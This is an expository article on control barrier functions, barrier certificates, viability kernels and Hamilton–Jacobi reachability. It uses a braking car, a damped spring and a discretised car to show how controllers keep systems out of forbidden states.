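# Control barrier functions and invariant sets for keeping systems out of forbidden states

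## States, trajectories and forbidden sets

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to steer systems that change over time, such as vehicles, aircraft, power plants and chemical reactors. Much of it concerns reaching a goal, such as bringing a satellite to the right orientation and holding it there. A smaller body of work concerns keeping a system out of certain conditions altogether, such as a car hitting a wall or a reactor exceeding a given temperature. A control barrier function (CBF) does this by assigning a number to every condition of the system. A controller uses that number, and how fast each possible action would lower it, to work out which actions keep the system out of the forbidden conditions for all future time. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, argued that control theorists had paid far less attention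 to safety in this sense than to reaching goals. They attributed the growing interest in safety partly to autonomous machines, which have to work in surroundings that nobody has mapped beforehand.

### State, control and trajectory

To predict where a car driving straight at a wall will be in three seconds, we need to know its distance from the wall, its speed, and what the driver will do with the brakes. Distance alone is not enough, because a car 30 m away at walking pace and a car 30 m away at 72 km/h have very different futures. Distance and speed together are the state of the car, and the braking is its input. Frazzoli (2011), in *Lecture 7* of an MIT course, defines the state at a given time as the information that, together with the inputs from then on, uniquely determines what the system does later. Once the state and those inputs are known, how the car reached that state makes no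 difference to the prediction.

Write d for the distance in metres and v for the speed in metres per second. The driver, or a computer, chooses a control input u, which here is the deceleration from the brakes, anywhere between zero and a maximum a that the tyres and the road allow. The dynamics are the rules by which the state changes under that input. With a prime for "rate of change", they are

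d′ = −v,  v′ = −u,  0 ≤ u ≤ a,

until the speed reaches zero, after which the car stands still. A starting state and a choice of inputs produce a trajectory, the path that the state traces over time. For larger systems control theorists write the same thing as x′ = f(x, u), where x is a list of perhaps a dozen numbers, but nothing essential changes.

A controller uses feedback when it chooses u based on the current state, for example by braking harder when the wall is nearer. Such a rule determines u at every state, and engineers call the system and the rule together a closed loop.

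The limit a matters because a car with unlimited brakes could stop anywhere, and most of the difficulties below would disappear. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety mechanisms for aircraft and other machines, includes such a limit from the start because an actuator has limited influence over where the state goes.

### Forbidden, permitted and safe

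The forbidden set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states with d < 0, where the front bumper is inside the wall. The states with d ≥ 0 make up the permitted set. It includes d = 0, where the bumper just touches the wall, because this simplifies the algebra. The requirements of the task determine both sets, independently of the dynamics.

A safe set is the set of states that a method is meant to keep the system in. By convention, it is described by a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, so the safe set consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0. Control theory has two closely related notions of what it means for a system to stay in a set.

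A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts inside it ever leaves it. Ames and colleagues define a closed loop as safe with respect to a set if the set is forward invariant. A set is controlled invariant if some choice of control, within the limits on u, can make it forward invariant. As *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) explains, controlled invariance means that a suitable controller exists, while forward invariance is a property of the closed loop under a particular controller.

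For systems that move in discrete steps, *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) defines a set as controlled invariant when every state in it has at least one available input that leads to a next state in the same set. Since that next state also has such an input, and so does the one after it, this single-step condition guarantees that the system can stay in the set indefinitely.

A usable safe set must therefore lie inside the permitted set and be controlled invariant. The permitted set itself meets the first condition but usually not the second. *SafeSpace* (2026) makes this point about constraint sets that come from the requirements of a problem, and *Braking within Barriers* (2025) makes it about vehicles with limited brakes.

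### The braking car

When the car is at the edge of the permitted set, with d = 0 and v > 0, the distance decreases at the rate v whatever the driver does, because the brakes affect the distance only by changing the speed. The state therefore leaves the permitted set immediately, so the set d ≥ 0 is not controlled invariant.

A collision can be unavoidable even when the car is still some distance from the wall. A car braking from speed v at its maximum deceleration a travels v²/(2a) metres before it stops. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with maximum braking of 5 m/s², that is 400/10 = 40 m. If the car is 30 m from the wall at that speed, its state is permitted, but full braking still brings it to the wall after two seconds, moving at 10 m/s. Any gentler braking brings it there sooner and faster.

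This suggests a better candidate for the safe set, namely the states in which the stopping distance still fits in front of the wall:

h(d, v) = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0.

To check that this set is controlled invariant, work out how h changes along a trajectory. From the dynamics,

h′ = −v + (v/a)·u = −v(1 − u/a).

Under full braking, u equals a, so the bracket is zero and h stays constant. A car that starts with h ≥ 0 and brakes fully keeps h ≥ 0 until it stops, and then it stays where it is. Some available control therefore keeps the state in the set forever. The set also lies inside the permitted set, because d is never smaller than h.

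The same formula shows that the car cannot avoid the wall from any state with h < 0. Since u can never exceed a, h′ is never positive, so h can never rise. At 30 m and 20 m/s, for example, h is −10. The car's speed therefore cannot drop below √(2·5·10) = 10 m/s before it reaches the wall, which is why full braking ended in a collision at exactly that speed. The set h ≥ 0 is the largest set from which this car can be kept safe, which control theorists call its viability kernel.

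The function h depends on speed, although the wall constrains only position. Yu's *Safety-Critical Control for Robots* notes that including velocity in the definition of unsafe states is an option for robots generally, so that a state can count as unsafe because of where the robot is heading as well as where it is. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives safety functions for ground and aerial robots the same form as the car's, a directly computed distance minus a nonnegative correction for the dynamics. The car's correction, v²/(2a), can be derived by hand, but the correction for most machines cannot.

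The example also shows the difference between the two kinds of invariance. A controller that never brakes harder than 2 m/s², for comfort, needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the car starts 60 m from the wall at that speed, its state lies well inside h ≥ 0, yet this controller drives it into the wall at between 12 and 13 m/s. The set is controlled invariant, since hard braking would have prevented the crash, but it is not forward invariant under this controller. Hobbs and colleagues insist that whether a safe set exists, and how large it is, depends on the controller, so it makes no sense to call a state safe without naming the controller.

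### Permitted but doomed

States like the one at 30 m have several names. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) gives that name to the set of states from which a collision will eventually occur regardless of any actions. *Inevitable collision states* extends the idea to moving obstacles, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses the term "losing set", which also includes the forbidden states. Here, "doomed" describes a permitted state from which no available control can prevent entry into the forbidden set.

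The size of the doomed part of the permitted set depends heavily on speed. With 5 m/s² of braking, the car needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, 40 m from 20 m/s and 160 m from 40 m/s. At very low speed, the doomed region is a thin strip in front of the wall, and a driver who thinks only about distance will rarely go wrong. LaValle notes that the region grows with the square of the speed while the obstacle stays the same size. More room to manoeuvre can shrink the region, since a vehicle moving in two dimensions may swerve round a small obstacle that it could not stop for. Many obstacles close together can make it much larger. In LaValle's example, a small aeroplane flies into a cave of winding corridors. If it will hit the rock however it is flown, the whole interior of the cave is doomed, and so is every state outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid the entrance.

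Distance is even less informative when obstacles move. Hobbs and colleagues describe a wingman who must stay at least 30 m from the lead aircraft. He may be slightly more than 30 m away but closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time, so a display of the current separation would show no violation even though one was already unavoidable.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system took over while the aircraft was still thousands of feet from the forbidden set. Waiting until the altitude itself was alarming could have used up the height needed for the pull-up.

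### Why checking the next state is not enough

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that some states have not failed yet but can no longer avoid failure. A safety mechanism that vetoes an action only when the predicted next state is forbidden can therefore fail, because it may let the system enter one of these states.

Suppose a computer runs such a check ten times a second while the driver keeps the car at a steady 20 m/s. The car covers 2 m per step, so the check does not intervene until the car is less than 2 m from the wall. The computer then brakes with full force, and the car hits the wall at about 19.5 m/s. Every action the check allowed led to a permitted state, but once the car was less than 40 m from the wall, even full braking could not have prevented the crash.

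Looking further ahead helps only if the computer looks far enough. Suppose it checks whether some way of braking keeps the car off the wall for the next two seconds. At 20 m/s, a car 30 m from the wall still passes this check even though it can't stop in time, because under full braking it reaches the wall just as the two seconds run out. The look-ahead has to cover the four seconds the car needs to stop, or eight seconds at 40 m/s, and no fixed horizon is long enough for every speed. Planning methods avoid this problem by restricting the states in which a plan can end. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a version in which the controller must always have a backup trajectory that leads to a small invariant set, which for a car could be standing still.

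The other remedy still looks one step ahead but changes what the computer checks that step against. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* states that the action must keep the present transition safe and send every possible successor state into a controlled invariant set. For the car, another tenth of a second at 20 m/s is acceptable only if at least 40 m remain afterwards, so the computer starts braking when the car is between 40 and 42 m from the wall, and the car stops before reaching it. The run-time check takes about as little computation as before, but the hard part is finding the controlled invariant set beforehand.

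### Safety and liveness

A car that never leaves the garage meets every requirement stated so far, because "safety" in this literature covers only part of what people want from a machine. The distinction between safety and liveness comes from computer science. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, defined safety properties as stating that something will not happen and liveness properties as stating that something must happen. Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" Is Sometimes "Not Never"*, gave the more familiar wording, in which safety means that "something bad never happens" and liveness that "something good must eventually happen".

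Lamport's 1977 example was two programs that share a buffer with room for a fixed number of messages. The safety property is that one program never adds a message to a full buffer and the other never takes one from an empty buffer. His proof shows that the programs start in a legitimate state and that every step from a legitimate state leads to another. In control terms, the legitimate states form a forward invariant set. The proof also needs facts about the programs' counters, so he had to require more of a legitimate state than bounds on the number of messages, much as d ≥ 0 had to be replaced with d ≥ v²/(2a).

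Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. If an execution violates a safety property, the violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing that follows can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of behaviour. They also proved that every property of an execution, in their formal sense, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "park within a metre of the wall without touching it" combines the two. "Reach the wall eventually" is a liveness property, but adding a deadline, as in "reach the wall within a minute", makes it a safety property by this definition, because the violation occurs at a definite moment and cannot be undone.

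In control theory, Ames and colleagues give invariance as an example of safety and convergence to a target state as an example of liveness. A system that does nothing satisfies all its safety properties, as noted in the software newsletter Computer Things. A proof of invariance is therefore no evidence that the machine will ever do its job, and a mechanism that enforces invariance can itself bring the machine to a standstill.

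### A conditional promise

A control barrier function guarantees that a system never enters the forbidden set if the system starts in the safe set, the model of its dynamics is right, and the controller always uses an input that the function allows. The proposed actions can come from a tired driver or an untested neural network, because a safety filter can check each one and replace the bad ones. The practical value of this guarantee depends on how often the conditions hold. Someone has to find a controlled invariant set, preferably a large one, and it is an open question how far computation or machine learning can do this for systems with more than a handful of state variables. Robots sharing a space may stay safe but block each other permanently. Brakes wear and roads get wet, so the braking deceleration a in the formula never exactly matches the car's. Fisheries scientists and climate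 economists have used the same reasoning, and researchers have begun to apply it to language models and software agents. In these areas, and even more in whole societies, it is unclear whether anyone can define the state, the dynamics and the forbidden set well enough for a proof of invariance to apply to the real system.

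## Invariant sets and barrier certificates

The formula for h′ in the braking car showed that full braking keeps the car in its safe set. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved a general test of this kind, which looks only at the boundary of the set. It applies to a closed loop, which can be written x′ = f(x). Write ∇h for the gradient of h, the list of its slopes in each direction. Under two conditions, discussed below, the set h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when

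h′(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 at every x with h(x) = 0.

The function h must not be decreasing anywhere on the boundary, because a trajectory moves continuously and can leave the set only there. Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020) state this condition geometrically in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*. At each boundary point, the motion must point into the set or run along its edge.

A car that always brakes at the full 5 m/s² has h′ = 0 on the boundary, so it passes. The controller that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² has h′ = −v(1 − 2/5) = −0.6v, so it fails at every boundary state in which the car is moving. For example, at 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, h falls by 12 metres per second. Neither calculation requires the car's trajectory. This is the theorem's main attraction, because most nonlinear equations have no formula for their solutions. According to Ames and colleagues, several mathematicians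 later found the result independently, including Bony and Brezis around 1970.

### Two ways to pass the test and still leave

If h is decreasing at some boundary point, a trajectory that starts there leaves the set immediately, so a set that fails the test is not invariant. A set that passes is guaranteed to be invariant only if the gradient of h is nonzero everywhere on the boundary and each starting state has only one trajectory. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) states both conditions explicitly.

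Their counterexample for the first condition is a point moving left along a line at constant speed, x′ = −1, with h = x³. The set h ≥ 0 consists of the points x ≥ 0. Here h′ = −3x², which is zero at the boundary point x = 0, so h passes the test. But a point that starts at 0 is at −t after time t, so it leaves the set immediately. The function x³ is flat at 0, so its rate of change is zero whichever way the point moves. Describing the same set with h = x gives h′ = −1 at the boundary, so h correctly fails the test.

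For the second condition, take x′ = −2√|x| with h = x, whose gradient is 1 everywhere. At x = 0 the speed is zero, so h passes the test. One solution from 0 stays there forever, but x = −t² is also a solution from 0, since its rate of change and −2√(t²) both equal −2t, and it leaves the set x ≥ 0. This can happen because the square root is infinitely steep at 0. Control theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming that f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its steepness is bounded near any state.

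The two failures are closely related. In the first example, h obeys h′ = −3(h²)^(1/3), which also has two solutions starting from 0, h = 0 and h = −t³. Konda and colleagues used this connection to replace the gradient condition with a limit on how fast h may fall over the whole region. The new condition also covers sets such as single points and closed curves, where the gradient of h must vanish.

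Nagumo's own theorem did not assume unique solutions. Ghorbal and Sogokon explain that he studied a weaker property, that at least one trajectory from each state in the set stays there. The set x ≥ 0 in the second example has this property, but this does not guarantee that a machine will stay in the set if the engineer cannot choose which solution it follows.

Sets with corners need a more general form of the theorem, because no single gradient describes the boundary at a corner. *The method of characteristics revisited* gives such a form in its chapter on Nagumo, replacing the gradient with the contingent cone, roughly the directions in which a point can move without immediately leaving the set.

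### Barrier certificates

Nagumo's theorem tests a set that someone has already proposed. An engineer checking a finished design usually starts with two other sets: the states in which the system may start and the forbidden set. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed looking for a function B that separates them, with

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
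- B(x) > 0 at every forbidden state,
- B′(x) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

They called such a function a barrier certificate. Its sign convention is the reverse of the one used for h, so the safe set here is B ≤ 0. The third condition is Nagumo's. The usual alternative is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state that a trajectory from a permitted start can reach. This is difficult when the dynamics are nonlinear or partly unknown, and a certificate makes it unnecessary. The third condition can also account for unknown disturbances by covering every disturbance within the stated bounds.

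The theorem as printed in 2004 omits the gradient condition, which the first counterexample shows it needs. With x′ = −1, starts at x ≥ 0 and a forbidden set x ≤ −1, the function B = −x³ meets all three conditions, yet every trajectory ends up in the forbidden set. Ames and colleagues, in the paper that gave control barrier functions their present form, also point out this omission. Prajna and Jadbabaie also gave a stricter version that requires B′ ≤ 0 at every state instead of only where B = 0. That version needs no gradient condition, because B can then never rise from zero or below to a positive value.

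The method also covers hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes, such as a thermostat turning a heater on. Each mode has its own function B, and a switch must not take the system from a nonpositive value to a positive one. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extends the method to random disturbances, where a certificate bounds the probability of reaching the forbidden set.

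### A certificate for a damped spring

Consider a weight on a spring with friction. With x for its displacement from rest and y for its velocity, and suitable units, the dynamics are

x′ = y,  y′ = −x − y.

Suppose the weight starts somewhere in the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, and its displacement must never reach 2. Try B = x² + y² − 1. It is at most zero at every start. Wherever x ≥ 2, it is at least 4 − 1 = 3, so it is positive on the whole forbidden set. Its rate of change is

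B′ = 2x·x′ + 2y·y′ = 2xy + 2y(−x − y) = −2y²,

which is never positive. The weight therefore stays in the disc and never reaches x = 2. The physical reason is that x² + y² is twice the energy of the weight and spring, and friction can only reduce it.

This certificate does not cover every safe starting state. At x = 1 and y = 1.9, x² + y² is 4.61. Every disc around the origin that contains this state also contains states with x ≥ 2, so no function of the form x² + y² − c can prove safety from there. But solving the equations shows that the weight swings out only to about x = 1.7 before turning back. A failed attempt at a certificate is therefore not evidence that the system is unsafe.

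### Why safety asks for less than a Lyapunov function

Control theorists already had a similar tool, the Lyapunov function, for proving that a system settles to a rest point. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory that has not yet reached that point. Every set of the form V ≤ c is then invariant, so V also proves safety if one of these sets contains every starting state and lies inside the permitted set.

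Ames and colleagues object that this is a much stronger requirement than safety. For the car, it would require that h never fall at any state. Since h′ = −v(1 − u/a), the car would have to brake fully whenever it was moving, even 500 m from the wall. Nagumo's condition requires full braking only when h = 0.

A barrier certificate doesn't require a rest point either. A boat drifting steadily east, with x′ = 1, never comes to rest. If it starts at x ≥ 0 and the reef lies at x ≤ −1, B = −x is a certificate.

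The stricter 2004 version, with B′ ≤ 0 everywhere, shares part of the problem because it makes every set B ≤ c invariant within the region where the condition holds. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) relaxes the condition to B′ ≤ λB for a λ chosen beforehand. If λ is negative, B may rise while it is below zero, but the maximum rate shrinks as B approaches zero. A more negative λ gives the system more freedom inside the safe set.

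### Searching for polynomials

Energy was an obvious candidate in the spring example, but for most systems nobody can guess a certificate, so Prajna and Jadbabaie used a computer to search for one. If f and B are polynomials and the sets are described by polynomial inequalities, then each condition on B requires some polynomial to be nonnegative, either everywhere or on some region. Deciding whether a general polynomial ever goes negative is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. They therefore required the polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stricter condition but easier to check.

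For the spring, −B′ = 2y² is already a square. The condition on the forbidden set x ≥ 2 follows from the identity

B − 4(x − 2) = (x − 2)² + y² + 3.

The right-hand side is at least 3, and 4(x − 2) is nonnegative wherever x ≥ 2, so B is at least 3 there. The factor 4 is a multiplier, which limits the claim to the relevant region. In general, the multipliers are sums of squares that the computer has to find along with B.

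The user chooses a degree and writes B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃x² + …. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials such as 1, x, y and x², and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding suitable coefficients and matrices is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem with efficient solvers. If the resulting identities hold exactly, anyone can check the proof by multiplying out the brackets.

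One of Prajna and Jadbabaie's examples was the same damped spring with a cubic term added to the force, where the term's strength was known only to within 10%. They computed a certificate of degree four. The starting set included states arbitrarily close to a second, unstable rest point, so there was no limit on how long the system could stay near that point before moving away. Computing the reachable states up to a fixed time therefore could not have settled the question exactly, whereas the certificate covers all future time.

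The polynomial's degree is the main limit on how large a system this approach can handle. A degree-four polynomial has 15 coefficients in two variables, 1,001 in ten and 10,626 in twenty. Prajna and Jadbabaie stress that the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables if the degree is fixed, but the degree needed is not known in advance. *Closure Certificates* (2023) proves that for every degree there is a safe system that no polynomial barrier certificate of that degree can prove safe. It proposes using functions of pairs of states instead. A linear function of this kind is enough for those systems, but searching for such functions generally takes more computation.

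Restricting the search to sums of squares also excludes some valid certificates. The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, for example, is never negative but is not a sum of squares. Systems with non-polynomial dynamics need a change of variables or an approximation first. Other researchers represent certificates with neural networks, which avoids choosing a polynomial degree but makes the certificates harder to verify.

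The third condition can also make certificates harder to find. If it requires B′ ≤ 0 everywhere, the average of two certificates is also a certificate, so the set of certificates is convex and the solver can search it directly. If it requires B′ ≤ 0 only where B = 0, the average may not be a certificate, because it is zero at different states. The constraints then include a product of two unknowns, B and a multiplier. Prajna and Jadbabaie fixed one, solved for the other, and alternated. In a hybrid example with three continuous variables, the first round proved safety for disturbances up to 0.005, the second up to 0.625 and the third up to the required 1. However, this procedure can get stuck and return a worse certificate than the best one available.

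### When a certificate exists

If the search fails, either no certificate exists or the search was too narrow. Converse theorems give conditions under which a safe system must have a certificate.

A safe system that moves in discrete steps always has a barrier certificate. Let B be −1 at every state that the system can reach from a permitted start, and 1 at every other state. No step can raise B, because a step from a reachable state leads to another reachable state. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) describes the existence of a certificate as necessary and sufficient for safety. But writing down this B requires knowing the reachable set, which certificates are meant to avoid computing. In continuous time, this B does not qualify as a certificate, because it jumps at the edge of the reachable set and so has no rate of change there.

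*On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) begins with a system of four states. The system starts in state 1, state 4 is forbidden, and arrows lead from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. A certificate here is a function B that never rises along an arrow and is higher at state 4 than at state 1. Prajna and Rantzer therefore maximized B₄ − B₁ subject to B never rising along an arrow. The maximum is zero, so no certificate exists, and the dual problem gives the unsafe route from 1 through 2 to 4. If the last arrow ran from 4 to 2 instead, B₄ − B₁ could be arbitrarily large, and a certificate would exist. Such systems always have either a certificate or an unsafe route.

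They proved the same for continuous systems on a bounded region, provided some function strictly decreases along every trajectory there. This condition excludes any region containing a rest point, such as the spring's resting position, because the function can't decrease where the state doesn't change. They suggest cutting out a small neighbourhood of the rest point, which works if trajectories can cross its edge in only one direction and it contains no starting or forbidden states.

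Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, replaced this condition with robustness. A system is robustly safe if it stays safe even when a sufficiently small error continually disturbs its dynamics. A robustly safe system has a certificate if the permitted set is bounded and the starting set does not touch the forbidden set. This certificate can be strict, meaning that B′ is negative wherever B = 0.

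A spring without friction shows why robustness matters. Its state moves in a circle, so if it starts inside the unit disc, it never gets beyond radius 2. The function x² + y² − 2 is an ordinary certificate for this system, but no strict one exists. A strict certificate would require the flow to cross the whole boundary of some bounded region inward, which would shrink the region's area, but rotation preserves area. The system isn't robustly safe either, since even a tiny constant outward push would eventually carry the state to radius 2. With friction, B = x² + xy + y² − 2 is a strict certificate, because it decreases at rate 2 everywhere on the boundary B = 0.

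*Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) studies the same question for control barrier functions, which limit how fast h may fall throughout the safe set. If the safe set is closed and bounded, every h that describes it and has a nonzero gradient on its boundary is a control barrier function. For unbounded sets, the paper gives an example where two functions describe the same safe set but only one is a control barrier function. The most general conditions under which a control barrier function exists are still unknown. None of these theorems bounds the degree of the polynomial needed, so an engineer who knows that a certificate exists still does not know how long to search for it.

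### Inductive invariants of programs

Lamport's proof about the shared buffer relied on what computer scientists call an inductive invariant, a statement that holds at the start of a program and that every step preserves. Suppose a program sets n to 0 and then repeatedly adds 2, and n must never equal 7. The statement "n is not 7" is always true but not inductive, because n = 5 satisfies it and the next step gives 7. The statement "n is even" is inductive, and it rules out 7. Ratschan treats "inductive invariant" and "positively invariant set" (another term for a forward invariant set) as two fields' names for the same thing.

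Unlike a program, a system in continuous time has no next step. Ghorbal and Sogokon therefore use induction over the real numbers. A statement holds at all times if it meets three conditions: it holds at time zero; whenever it holds at a moment, it also holds for some short time afterwards; and whenever it holds throughout some short time before a moment, it also holds at that moment.

They use this to derive a test that needs neither a gradient nor a smooth boundary. Every trajectory that starts in the set must stay there for some short time, and every trajectory that reaches a state outside the set must already have been outside for some short time before. In the example with h = x³, the trajectory starting at 0 leaves the set immediately, so the set fails the test, as it should. When the dynamics are polynomial and the set is described by polynomial inequalities, a computer can always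 decide whether the test holds. Ghorbal and Sogokon implemented two procedures for this, and the newer one was much faster on sets that combine many inequalities. Both procedures only decide whether a given set is invariant, so a person or another program still has to propose the set.

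## The viability kernel, the largest set from which safety can be kept

Nagumo's test and barrier certificates require someone to propose a set or a function first. The viability kernel is the natural choice for any system and forbidden set. A few lines of algebra gave the braking car's kernel, d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0, but finding the kernel for most systems requires a computer.

### Aubin's viability theory

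The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began developing viability theory in 1976 and set it out in his book *Viability Theory* (1991). He meant it for biology, economics and ecology as well as engineering. In many of those fields nobody is clearly steering, so the theory starts from a description that does not mention a controller, the differential inclusion

x′ ∈ F(x).

Here F(x) is the set of all velocities the system could have at state x, whereas an ordinary differential equation gives only one. For the braking car, F(d, v) contains every pair (−v, −u) with u between 0 and a. Many trajectories therefore start from the same state, one for each way of braking.

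The viability kernel of the permitted set is the set of states from which at least one trajectory stays permitted forever. Requiring all trajectories to stay permitted gives a smaller set, the invariance kernel. For the car, the invariance kernel contains only the states in which it is parked, because a moving car hits the wall if nobody brakes. The viability kernel therefore applies when somebody can choose the trajectory, and the invariance kernel applies when nobody can. Either kernel can be empty. For example, a vehicle that cannot turn or go slower than 1 m/s will eventually hit the wall from any distance, so its viability kernel is empty.

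A largest controlled invariant set always exists, because the union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. From any state in the union, the controller can use the rule that works for whichever of the sets contains that state. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), a paper on fisheries, describes the kernel as the union of all "viability domains", the theory's term for controlled invariant sets. So any controlled invariant set an engineer finds inside the permitted set is part of the kernel, even if the rest of the kernel is unknown.

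Aubin's theory also includes a regulation map, which lists, for each state in the kernel, the controls that keep the system viable. The list contains every braking level when the car is well inside its kernel, but only full braking when the car is at the edge and still moving.

### Deleting states with no surviving successor

A simplified car shows how a computer can find the kernel. Its speed is a whole number from 0 to 4, and its gap to the wall is also a whole number. At each step the driver changes the speed by at most one, within those limits, and the gap then shrinks by the new speed. A state is permitted if the gap is at least 0.

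The algorithm starts with all permitted states. In each pass, it deletes every state from which no choice leads to a state that survived the previous pass. It stops when a pass deletes nothing.

At speed 4, the driver's best choice is to brake to speed 3, which uses up 3 units of gap. The first pass therefore deletes all states at speed 4 with a gap below 3. It also raises the required gap at speed 3 from 0 to 2, so in the second pass a car at speed 4 needs 3 + 2 = 5. The second pass raises the requirement at speed 3 to 3, so in the third pass a car at speed 4 needs 3 + 3 = 6. A fourth pass changes nothing.

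| Speed | Gap required at the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The final requirement at speed v is v(v − 1)/2, the distance the car covers while braking to a stop. The states left after k passes are those from which the car can avoid the wall for at least k steps. Stopping the algorithm too early is therefore the same mistake as checking too short a horizon, and it leaves states in the set from which the car cannot avoid a collision.

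Under the resulting regulation map, a new speed w is allowed if the gap is at least w + w(w − 1)/2 = w(w + 1)/2, which is 1, 3, 6 and 10 for speeds 1 to 4. With a gap of 8 at speed 3, for example, the driver may brake or hold the speed but may not accelerate.

Real distances and speeds are not whole numbers. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) points out that the exact algorithm would then have to manipulate arbitrary sets, which a computer cannot do. In 1994 Patrick Saint-Pierre published a version that works on a grid of states. A successor rarely falls on a grid point, so his algorithm enlarges the set of possible successors until it reaches nearby points. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) explains that the result converges to the true kernel as the grid spacing and the time step shrink to zero in the right proportion, but that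 on any actual grid it generally includes some states outside the kernel.

The simplified car shows how this happens. Suppose the grid contains only odd gaps, and the algorithm accepts a successor if a surviving grid point lies within one unit of it. From speed 4 and gap 5, braking leads to speed 3 and gap 2. The nearby grid point at speed 3 and gap 3 survives, so the algorithm keeps the starting state, although the real car would need one more unit of gap to stop. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that computed kernels may include unsafe states in this way, and offers a method whose errors fall on the safe side at any grid resolution.

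### The Hamilton–Jacobi value function

The deletion algorithm only determines whether a state is in the kernel. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability also gives the margin. Let l(x) be the signed distance from state x to the forbidden set, which is negative inside that set. The value V(x) is the lowest value l reaches along the trajectory from x when the controller steers to keep that minimum as high as possible. The kernel is the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0.

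In discrete time, the closest approach happens either now or later, and the controller can influence only what happens later. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the resulting equation:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(next state) }.

Starting with V = l and repeatedly applying the right-hand side solves the equation. For the simplified car, l is the gap d. At speed 4, the successive values of V are d, d − 3, d − 5 and d − 6, and then V stops changing. At that speed and a gap of 9, the final V is 3, so the car can stop with 3 units to spare. After each round, the states with V ≥ 0 are exactly those that survive the corresponding deletion pass.

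The continuous version comes from making the time step very short. Let V(x, τ) be the best closest approach over the next τ seconds. If the closest approach is happening now, V = l. Otherwise V stays constant along the best trajectory while the remaining time runs down, which gives

∂V/∂τ = max over u of ∇V·f(x, u).

Wang and colleagues combine the two cases into one condition,

min{ −∂V/∂τ + max over u of ∇V·f(x, u), l − V } = 0,  with V(x, 0) = l(x).

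For safety over all future time, τ must grow until V stops changing, so that ∂V/∂τ is zero. We can check this on the braking car, with l = d and V = d − v²/(2a). Then ∇V·f is the h′ found earlier, whose maximum is zero under full braking, and l − V = v²/(2a) is never negative, so the smaller of the two is zero, as required. The function h from the car example is therefore the Hamilton–Jacobi value function, and full braking, which attains the maximum, is the best safety controller.

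V often has kinks where two ways of escaping are equally good, so it has no gradient there. Mathematicians therefore use a generalized kind of solution, called a viscosity solution, which grid methods approximate. Wang and colleagues also note that V may be discontinuous when the horizon is infinite, and suggest discounting the future to prevent this.

### A disturbance that does its worst

So far the controller's choices have determined the next state. Suppose the road is icy and a moving car may slide one extra unit at each step. From speed 4, the car makes three more moves before it stops, at speeds 3, 2 and 1, so ice can add 3 units to its stopping distance. The required gap rises from 6 to 9, and the three passes now give 4, 7 and 9. If a parked car could also slide one unit at every step, no gap would be large enough and the kernel would be empty.

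The algorithm now keeps a state only if some control leads to a surviving state under every possible disturbance. In the continuous equation, the maximum over u becomes a maximum over u of the minimum over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d), where d now stands for the disturbance. If "no disturbance" is one of the possibilities, this change cannot raise V, so the new kernel lies inside the old one. Widening the bounds on the disturbance can shrink it further.

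*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game in which one player steers away from the forbidden set and the other steers towards it. The second player can take the first player's current choice into account. Wind does not react to a pilot in this way, but the model still applies because a safety guarantee must cover the worst possible wind for every choice the pilot makes. In a standard test problem with two aircraft, the opponent is real. The pursuer's turning is the disturbance, and the states outside the kernel are those from which the pursuer can force a collision.

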